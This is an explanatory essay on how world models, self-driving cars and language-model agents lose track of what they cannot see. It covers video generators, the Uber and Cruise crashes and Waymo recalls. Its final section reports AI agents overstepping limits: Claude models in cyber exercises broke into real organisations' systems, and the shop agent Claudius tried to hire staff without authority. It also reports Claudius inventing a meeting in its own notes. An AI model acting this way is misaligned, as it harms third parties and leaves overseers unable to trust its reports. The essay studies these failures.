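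Genie 4 is too recent for their test. Google DeepMind announced it in October 2026, and The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. After Genie 4's wider release in November, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) put the limit on continuous use at about one minute. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* acknowledges that visual details and object permanence can still drift, especially in longer sessions or when the user moves around.

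*WanderBench* (2026) found a similar problem in eight other recent models that let a user revisit a real recorded event from new camera angles. As clips grew longer, the models preserved the static scene and picture quality but fell out of sync with the recorded event.

### Physical laws or the nearest training case

Veo 3 can show a mattress deflating, perhaps because it learned a law about air, or perhaps only because it was trained on many similar videos. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart. They trained video generators from scratch on simple animations of shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or fell along a curve, so they always knew the correct next frame.

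The generators made nearly perfect predictions for new videos with speeds and sizes in the training range. Outside that range, their errors were roughly ten times as large, and neither bigger models nor more data solved the problem. In one experiment, the training videos showed slow and fast balls but none in between. When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a medium speed, the generated ball drifted away from that speed, although no force acted on it.

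Kang and colleagues concluded that the generators copied the most similar training case. Colour had the most influence on which case counted as similar, followed by size, speed and shape. A ball could turn into a square if squares had been that colour in training.

More varied training scenes helped when the test combined familiar objects in new ways. When the researchers increased the number of scene templates from 6 to 60, the share of physically wrong videos fell from 67 to 10 per cent. This resembles the Manhattan experiments, where a model learned more from random routes than from efficient ones.

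Those generators were small. Veo 3 and Genie 4 learned from far more varied video, but a larger training set makes copying harder to detect, because almost any test scene will resemble something in it. Researchers can rarely inspect a company's training videos to check whether a scene was copied.

Newer physics tests check for specific violations instead. *RoboProbe* (2026) examines generated videos of robots for faults in contact, object persistence and solidity. In the contact test, Gemini receives 16 frames spread evenly over a video and judges whether anything moves without a plausible physical contact, such as a cup that lifts before the gripper reaches it. The frames from a ten-second video would be about two-thirds of a second apart, so Gemini could miss a brief gap between the gripper and the cup.

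A general score for picture quality could miss such faults. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, distinguish errors of appearance, such as a blurred texture, from errors of dynamics, such as a glass that may look flawless in every frame but shatters before anything hits it.

### Stored memory, 3D scenes and latent states

One remedy for lost objects is to store past images and retrieve the relevant ones when the camera returns. VMem, one of the models that Ma and colleagues examined but did not score, works this way. It reproduced the original view quite accurately, including the parts that should have changed. In effect, it applies the logicians' default rule for the frame problem, which is to assume that nothing has changed unless there is evidence that it has. This works for the sink but fails for the bath, because a camera facing the wall records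 no evidence of the bath changing.

Another remedy is to build a 3D record of the scene and use it to draw the view from each new camera position. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this and other approaches in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, using 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one scene, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed, but often it was still on the floor, had vanished or had split into two cats.

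Only 2,073 of the videos hid the object and brought it back clearly enough to judge. An AI model scored these from 0 to 1 by answering yes-or-no questions about them. GEN3C, which builds a 3D record from a source video, brought the object back in 73 per cent of its videos, more than any other model. Generators that took only a text prompt did so in 1 to 13 per cent of theirs. Their rates were low mostly because they kept the object on screen.

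GEN3C scored 0.71 on the state of the returning object when the event moved the object to a new place, but 0.56 when the object changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over. A 3D record made when the bathwater was 20 centimetres deep can supply the correct view of the tub from any angle, but it can't show the three centimetres of water added since.

The score for returning objects did not improve with model size, falling from 0.66 in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of one model to 0.62 in the 14-billion-parameter version. This is reasonable evidence that the larger size did not help, but fewer than a fifth of each version's videos could be scored, so the drop is weak evidence of harm.

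Some designers try to explicitly update objects while they are out of view. *World Observer* (2026) describes HyDRA as using a dynamic memory to continue unseen motion, and LiveWorld as advancing hidden states through simulation or motion planning. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, HyDRA scored 0.45 for the state of returning objects, the lowest of all 23 models, and LiveWorld scored 0.60, below GEN3C's overall score of 0.64. Having a mechanism for updating hidden objects evidently does not ensure that the updates are correct.

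*World Observer* uses a panoramic video that keeps recording what happens outside the camera's view. This record can also be used to check the result. An AI judge can assess whether a dog looks natural when it comes back into view, but it needs such a record to verify where the dog went. A panorama still can't show the inside of a closed cupboard, and the system has to generate scenery in every direction even though the user sees only part of it.

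A *latent state* is a more general solution because the model can update it at every step without an image of the object. The water level would be part of the state, and each frame would be a view of that state. But according to Ma and colleagues, existing models with a separate state have mostly worked in simple, synthetic environments, such as worlds made of blocks. The state can also become inaccurate. In Bao's pendulum experiment, the energy-like quantity drifted during rollouts even though it should have stayed constant. Lu and colleagues suggest a training objective that checks the final state of a hidden event, which would reward a model for keeping track of the water.

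### Predicting features instead of pixels

The information a latent state keeps depends on what the model has to predict from it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that models should not predict pixels, because much of what a camera records is both unpredictable and unimportant.

Suppose a car drives past a tree whose leaves cover 10,000 pixels, and each pixel is equally likely to be dark (0) or light (1) in the next frame. The best guess for each is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, or 2,500 for the tree. Training can't reduce this. If the car covers 500 pixels, putting it in completely the wrong place adds at most about 1,000 to the error, counting both the pixels it should have covered and those it wrongly covers. The leaves therefore account for most of the error, although only the car's position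 matters to someone crossing the road.

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, avoids this by predicting features, the numbers that an encoder computes from an image or video. Let x be the visible part of a video and y a part that the training procedure hides. An encoder E computes features of x, and a predictor P uses them to estimate the features of y. A second encoder, Ē, computes the features that the estimate should match. Training reduces the difference

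| P(E(x)) − Ē(y) |.

If Ē produces the same features for every arrangement of leaves, the leaves no longer add to the error. But Ē could also produce the same features for every video, and then the error would fall to zero and the model would learn nothing. V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, guards against this by making Ē a slowly changing average of past versions of E, instead of training it directly to reduce the error.

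The researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor of how V-JEPA 2's features change when a robot arm moves. For a task such as placing a cup, the system is given a photograph of the goal. It predicts the features that would follow from many possible movements and chooses the movement whose predicted features are closest to those of the photograph. Choosing each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video.

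LeCun's approach is faster, but generating pixels has advantages too. A person can watch a generated video and notice that a cup is floating, but can't spot that error by looking at a list of features. Engineers can also feed generated images to any robot or car that normally uses a camera. And current generators don't have to blur the picture by averaging over the possible arrangements of leaves, because they can produce one plausible arrangement, though the leaves still use up some of the model's capacity.

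Feature prediction also risks losing important details, because training measures how predictable a detail is, not how much it matters. A hairline crack in a glass is hard to predict from its surroundings, and in most clips it doesn't affect what happens next. An encoder can therefore ignore the crack with almost as little penalty in training as it gets for ignoring the leaves, but a robot that grips the glass may break it. The encoder is more likely to keep a brake light, because it helps predict that a car will slow down. Pixel prediction instead tends to lose details that cover few pixels, which is why the racing-game compressor dropped the road tiles.

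V-JEPA 2.1 (2026) counts errors on the visible patches of a video as well as the hidden ones, to preserve more local detail. Engineers can also use linear probes to check whether an encoder has kept a particular feature, such as cracks, but they have to think of that feature first.

Predicting features alone does not solve the problem of the bath either. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 predicts from the features of recent frames, so an object that left the view long ago may be missing from its input. Chen and Zhu cite the original V-JEPA as evidence that object permanence can emerge from this kind of training. But current video models scored at or near chance on IntPhys 2, a harder test of telling possible events from impossible ones that Meta released alongside V-JEPA 2.

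### Training and testing robots and cars

These gaps become a safety problem when engineers use a generated world in place of the real one. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* proposes training autonomous vehicles in Genie 3's simulated environments. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*.

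The resulting Waymo World Model generates both camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with lasers. Waymo's announcement included scenes that a test fleet would rarely or never encounter, such as a tornado and an elephant in the road. Waymo's engineers can change the car's route, the layout of the road and the behaviour of other road users.

Suppose a child is walking towards the road at 1.5 metres per second when a parked van blocks the car's view for two seconds. The child should reappear three metres further on, perhaps in the car's lane. If the simulator freezes the child while the van is in the way, the car will pass safely, and the engineers won't learn whether it would have braked.

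Suppose a car never slows down beside parked vans and would hit a pedestrian in 50 of 1,000 such encounters. If the simulator freezes the hidden pedestrian in a random 80 per cent of cases, and a frozen pedestrian is never in the way, 1,000 simulated encounters will produce about 10 collisions. The car will look five times safer than it is, and running more simulations will only make the wrong figure more precise. Training in this simulator would also be risky, because the car could learn to rely on the error, as the Doom agent did with its fireballs.

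Waymo's simulator may not have the fault. Ma and colleagues tested the general version of Genie 3, and Waymo's control over other road users might supply the record of hidden objects that Genie 3 lacks. Researchers could check by recreating real drives in which a second vehicle recorded what happened behind the van, then comparing that recording with the simulation.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose judging a model's errors by their effect on decisions. They call an error *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant comparison between plans, such as which plans are feasible or which is safest. By this standard, a missing child matters more than a wrong shade of sky, which doesn't matter at all. They also warn that a representation can be enough to predict reward but lack a fact the system needs to choose the safe action.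 A realistic picture can hide the omission, and a compact latent state can make it hard to find.

A robot arm's success often depends on contact, support and fragility, which can matter much more than picture quality. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a predicted hand can reach the right object while the grip, friction or force is wrong. Some of the systems it surveys therefore predict contact directly, using touch sensors as well as cameras. *SafeStage* (2026) describes a robot, not using a world model, that has to put a coffee can on a plate while the can is supporting a bottle. The robot moves the can first, and the bottle falls. A test that checks only whether the can reached the plate would count this as a success.

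A model can help prevent such accidents without producing sharp images. The robot in *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates low-resolution videos of what might happen next. A separate component estimates the risk in each predicted outcome, and the robot retreats if the risk is too high. In tests on a real arm, this prevented objects from toppling.

The prediction itself may be wrong, so *When World Models Lie* (2026) adds a check during operation. A safety filter compares the model's predictions with what the robot's sensors then record, and adjusts its estimate of the danger according to the error. In one simulated example, the filter rescued the arm by switching to a safety policy earlier than the other methods. But the check works only if the sensors can detect the error. If the model has lost track of a bottle behind a coffee can, the cameras may show exactly what it predicted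 until the bottle falls.

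## Self-driving cars whose categories did not fit the scene

A driverless car has to predict what everything around it will do next. In many such cars, engineers choose the categories of objects in advance, such as vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Fixed categories make a model easy to inspect, but a real scene can contain things that don't fit neatly into any of them. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

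### From sensor returns to a predicted path

A *modular* driving system works in stages, each passing its results to the next. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, described the stages in Uber's car in its final report on the crash.

The car had a lidar on its roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software combined their measurements into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed, a heading and one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The software also linked each object's successive positions into a track of its movement.

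The software used an object's class to assign it a *goal*, the movement expected of it. It gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and could give a bicycle the same goal. It gave no goal to an object classed as "other" and predicted that the object would stay where it was. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal either, but the software could predict that they would cross if it had consistently classified them as pedestrians and measured their speed. The software combined an object's goal with its track to produce several possible paths. If one of these met the car's own path, the planner changed the car's speed or direction.

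The same measurements could therefore lead to different predictions. Suppose an object is three metres to the left of the car's lane and moving sideways towards it at 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, the object would reach the lane in two seconds. But if the software classes the object as a vehicle, it may predict that the object will drive past in the next lane. If the software classes it as "other", it may predict that the object will not move.

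An object's track could have corrected such mistakes, but the software stopped using the track and treated the object as new whenever its class changed.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was heading north at about 44 mph, at night, on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. The woman was walking from the median on the car's left towards the right-hand lane, where the car was, at a spot with no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what the software recorded about her.

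| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between left lane and still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
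| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Most times the software reclassified the pedestrian, it had no tracking history to work from and predicted that she would stay still. When a class lasted long enough for a short history to build up, the software used the goal assigned to that class and predicted that she would move along the left lane, at right angles to the direction she was walking. Neither prediction put her in front of the car.

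At 1.5 seconds, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. That plan would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, the plan no longer worked. The software then placed her in the car's path, but only after she had already entered it.

Her motion would have been a better guide than any of these classes. She was about 3 metres from the median when the radar first detected her, and the middle of the car's lane was about 12 metres from it. If she kept a steady pace, she was walking at roughly

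(12 − 3) / 5.6 ≈ 1.6 metres per second.

Extending that motion in a straight line would have put her in the car's lane at about the moment the car arrived.

The NTSB gives three reasons for the failed prediction: the software did not identify her as a pedestrian, it ignored her tracking history when it reclassified her, and it assigned no goal to people crossing outside a crosswalk. Correcting one of these problems might have been enough to prevent the failure. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted her path from her speed. Keeping her tracking history would have given it evidence that she was moving sideways, although the goal it assigned to a vehicle or bicycle might still have outweighed that evidence.

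According to one passage in the report, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. That fits poorly with the report's description of the software, in which location affected a pedestrian's goal but not the classification. The bicycle may be part of the explanation, since someone walking beside one has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, but it doesn't explain why the software also classified her as a vehicle.

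Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber ran its own simulation using the sensor data from the crash and a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much difference keeping earlier positions would have made on its own.

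### A second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had recognised that a collision was imminent, so the failure after that was in how the car acted.

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software held back the brakes for one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The software did not warn the driver when this delay began. If the car still could not avoid the collision when the delay ended, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

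A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. From the speeds in the NTSB table, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the danger. At 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, the distance it needed to stop under Uber's limit was

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which shortens the braking distance to about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might just have stopped the car in time, but brakes take a moment to respond, so a collision at a much lower speed would have been more likely.

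The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled during automated driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, kept Volvo's system switched on and removed the one-second delay.

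### The safety driver and the company

Uber relied on a person in the driver's seat to make up for these limitations. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

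The car's wrong predictions and the driver's inattention were separate failures, and the NTSB treated the company's decisions as a further one. Uber recorded its drivers but rarely checked the footage, and it had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It also lacked a corporate safety plan. The pedestrian's decision to cross in front of the car was unsafe too, and the NTSB said methamphetamine may have impaired her judgement.

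Uber's staff already knew that people occasionally crossed the road away from crosswalks, a situation its software did not allow for. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, drivers had reported meeting such pedestrians, and Uber trained drivers to expect them.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company largely owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove forward about six metres with her underneath it.

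Cruise (2024) paid for two reviews of the collision and submitted them to a California regulator. The engineering firm Exponent examined the car, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its published review is heavily redacted. Outsiders therefore can't fully check Exponent's account of the software.

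According to Exponent, the car had correctly classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before they collided. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either would enter the car's path, and did not account for what might happen if they hit each other.

The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, and the car would have had to brake by then to prevent it. It began to brake half a second later and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

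The car's behaviour after the impact is harder to defend. To choose a response, the software estimated which side of the car had been hit from the object's tracked position just before contact. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side collision.

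The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but its response to this side collision was to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the car's stopping place. The car moved off again after less than a tenth of a second and reached 7.7 mph.

Pulling out of traffic, which can be sensible after a minor side scrape, was dangerous here because a person was under the car and the software did not represent her. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The wheels also provided evidence, since the anti-lock brakes activated when a front wheel ran over her and the traction control activated as her body resisted the car's movement. The car finally stopped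 because one rear wheel was no longer turning like the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Cruise's collision software responded to every object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so the changing classes that mattered so much in Tempe made no difference to this manoeuvre. The software was wrong about the woman's position, so a broader list of classes would not have corrected the mistake.

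A response that accounted for uncertainty might have helped. Suppose that driving on with a person under the car is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. The car should then stay where it is if the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 10,000. The single label "side collision" does not include that chance. Exponent similarly said that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

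Quinn Emanuel's review found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff played or tried to play the full video in those meetings but did not mention the dragging aloud, and in three of them a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The law firm found no proof of intent to mislead, but it interviewed only people who worked for Cruise. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that this was partly because the state's motor vehicle department said the company had failed to disclose what happened after the first impact.

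### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

Public notices about more recent incidents are much less detailed. They describe what a car did, and sometimes the remedy, but not what its software recorded from moment to moment. Readers therefore often have to infer whether the fault lay in the car's representation of the scene or in its actions.

The longest-running case concerns Waymo's cars and school buses. Drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over the problem in December 2025 to update their software. The recall described cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then passed it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta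 another six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing.

A car that stops for a school bus and then moves off has evidently detected some reason to stop. It might have classified the bus correctly but followed a faulty rule about when to continue, or it might have represented the bus as an ordinary stopped vehicle, which a driver may pass once the way looks clear. The public descriptions fit both explanations. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know whether the software detected the bus's lights and stop sign, and whether it still detected them when the car moved off.

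Waymo's first remedy may not have addressed the cause. The company finished the update in November 2025, but BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin district counted at least five violations after Waymo told it of a fix. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating whether the remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency as saying most incidents happened after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but illegal passes can go unreported.

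Flooded roads offer somewhat better evidence of a fault in how a car acts rather than in what it represents. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes a recall of 3,791 cars that might detect standing water on a higher-speed road and slow down, but not stop. In April, an empty car drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software had represented the water, at least as a reason for caution. But it may not have represented whether the water was too deep to cross, which mattered most and is hard to judge from the surface. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, which keeps cars away from such roads without requiring them to measure the water.

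A third recall points more clearly to a missing representation. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents in which Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. A planned update is meant to help the cars avoid entering these zones and detect when they are in one. If that is the right remedy, the software did not reliably distinguish closed sections of road from open ones. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until the update is ready.

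In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. According to the company, the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before the impact. If so, it represented the child correctly as soon as its sensors could detect one, and it acted on that information. But it may have needed to go more slowly in the first place, because it was near a school, where a parked SUV might well hide a child. A car can allow for that possibility before it detects anyone. Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. NHTSA is investigating.

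### When one network learns to drive

In *end-to-end* driving, engineers train a single neural network to turn sensor data into a steering and speed plan, often by imitating recorded human drivers. This approach does not require a fixed list of object classes, so nobody has to decide whether a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, or write a rule for what happens to her track when her classification changes. The network's latent state could represent her shape and sideways motion together.

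It could also leave them out. Suppose a network learns from a million short recordings, and ten of them show someone pushing a bicycle across a road away from a crosswalk. If its average error is 1 on ordinary recordings and 100 on those ten, the ten contribute only about 0.1 per cent of the total error, so training does little to improve the network's predictions for them. Engineers can collect more examples of such scenes, give them extra weight or generate them with a simulator such as the Waymo World Model, but they have to think of the scene first, just as they would before adding a class.

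End-to-end driving also makes crashes harder to investigate. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded a class and a predicted path at each moment. An end-to-end network doesn't have to produce either. Engineers can train it to output both, or use probes to look for them inside the network, but they would then have to check that the network used that information to steer.

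Many systems combine the two approaches. Cruise's car used a deep-learning model to predict how tracked objects would move given the surrounding scene, but earlier stages still had to supply the objects. After the San Francisco collision, the decisive error occurred in another part of the system, which sorted impacts into front, rear and sides. Replacing one stage with a learned model leaves the categories in the other stages in place.

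Neither the Uber nor the Cruise crash shows whether end-to-end cars are safer. That would require crash rates for both designs on similar roads.

### Crash rates

Investigators study a crash because it was serious, so such cases cannot show how often crashes happen. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. These figures do not give a rate without the distance the cars drove.

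The San Francisco collision was the first in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian, and Cruise reported that its cars had driven more than five million miles by then. One collision is too little data for a precise estimate of the underlying rate. If such injuries happen at random and at a constant rate, a first one after five million miles is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an average of anything from one per 1.4 million miles to one per 200 million.

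Waymo claims that its cars have 80 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers, 91 per cent fewer causing serious injury and 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians, BGR reports. The comparison depends on which human drivers and roads the company uses as the baseline. If the figures are roughly right, Waymo's cars are much safer overall than the recalls alone would suggest.

A driverless fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still be dangerous in one situation. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, one of them beside a school bus, while a driverless fleet covering the same distance has ten beside school buses and ten elsewhere. The fleet has 80 per cent fewer injury crashes in total, but ten times as many beside school buses. The reports from Austin and Atlanta count illegal passes, not injuries, so they do not show that Waymo's cars are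 anywhere near this dangerous. To measure the risk, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and how often human drivers pass such buses illegally.

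## Language-model agents that misread their situation

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as sending a message or running a search, and receives the result, usually as text. Like an end-to-end driving network, the model doesn't depend on a fixed list of object classes, but the agent often has no direct view of its surroundings. If no text mentions that a customer is joking or that a computer belongs to a stranger, the agent has to infer it.

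An operator writes the agent's instructions, often in a *system prompt* that the model reads before anything else. Tools return search results, messages and error reports. The agent can also write notes for itself, which it needs on long jobs because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its *context window*. When the history no longer fits, the notes stand in for it, much as a latent state does in a learned world model. Everything else the agent knows comes from training, which may include a lot about shops in general without including this morning's delivery.

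A new shop assistant knows that the money is real and can usually tell the manager from a customer. A language-model agent in the same job receives messages from both the manager and customers as lines of text with names attached. Even if the agent has a relevant fact, it must recognise that the fact matters now. This problem of judging relevance is the wider form of the frame problem.

### A shop run by Claude

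In 2025, Anthropic and the AI evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The staff nicknamed the agent Claudius.

According to its system prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also included the machine's address and capacity, and said that people at Andon Labs would restock it for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. Claudius could search the web, exchange messages with customers on Slack, the workplace messaging platform, change prices and keep notes. Its listed tools did not include a camera, so it depended on people and the checkout system to learn what was happening at the machine. Some of its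 information was also wrong. Its email tool could not send real emails, and the wholesaler it wrote to was Andon Labs.

The shop lost money, most steeply on tungsten cubes, which one employee had requested as a joke and others then wanted too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. This was an error of missing context, although Claudius could have found the cost with a search. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Anthropic does not say whether Claudius had ever received the correct account details, so Claudius may have lacked them or lost track of them.

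In other cases, Claudius had the information and judged it badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after another customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it held the same drink for free. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. When one of them observed that employees made up 99 per cent of its customers, Claudius agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have lost the decision from its context or given in to the next request. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to please customers.

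Claudius's behavior at the end of March is even harder to attribute to missing information, because its system prompt had told it that it was a digital agent. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, Claudius recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, the team had explained that someone had modified Claudius to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius then returned to normal, but relying on such notes is risky because an agent that reads them later may have no way to tell an invented event from a real one.

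### What records and procedures improved

Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 for the second phase (*Project Vend*, 2025). It also gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, a web browser, a tool for setting reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory system now always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

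Anthropic counts among the most effective changes a requirement that Claudius check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a product request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the records and procedures, because the model and its instructions also changed, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Running the old model with the new tools would help separate these causes.

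Anthropic also set up a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius, the shopkeeper, but this worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model, so Cash tended to miss the same things as Claudius.

The new records were also little help with facts that nobody had thought to record. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the January price of a large quantity of onions, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The law may well have been in the model's training data, but nothing had prompted the model to check. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire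 anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum.

Claudius was also poor at working out who could decide what. During a vote on a name for the manager agent, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole section of the company had voted for one option. Claudius accepted this, then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that an employee named Mihir now ran the business. The project's overseers had to retake control. To avoid this, the agent needed to know what the vote was for and whether one person could speak for the others, which a longer list of past orders would not have included.

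### Evaluations that reached real organisations

Confusion about what was permitted did much more harm in a set of cybersecurity tests. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, a model tries to retrieve secret information from another computer in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment.

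In each case, the prompt described the model's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. The prompts also did not limit where the model could look for the secret. The three models differed in how they interpreted signs that their surroundings were real.

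| Model | Sign of a real setting | Interpretation in the model's written reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company shared the fictional target's name | The company was real but part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software repository accepted its upload, and outside systems installed it | The repository and the systems were simulated | Continued |
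| Internal research model | A system it had entered belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise | Simulated at first, then real | Stopped |

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing harmful software would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities for its connections, and partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. The authorities and the date were both genuine, and fifteen real systems ran the software it uploaded. A model trained mostly on data from earlier years may well treat the current date as suspect.

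In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to this kind of false belief and described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. It pointed out that realistic details are common in such exercises, so they are not clear evidence that a target is real.

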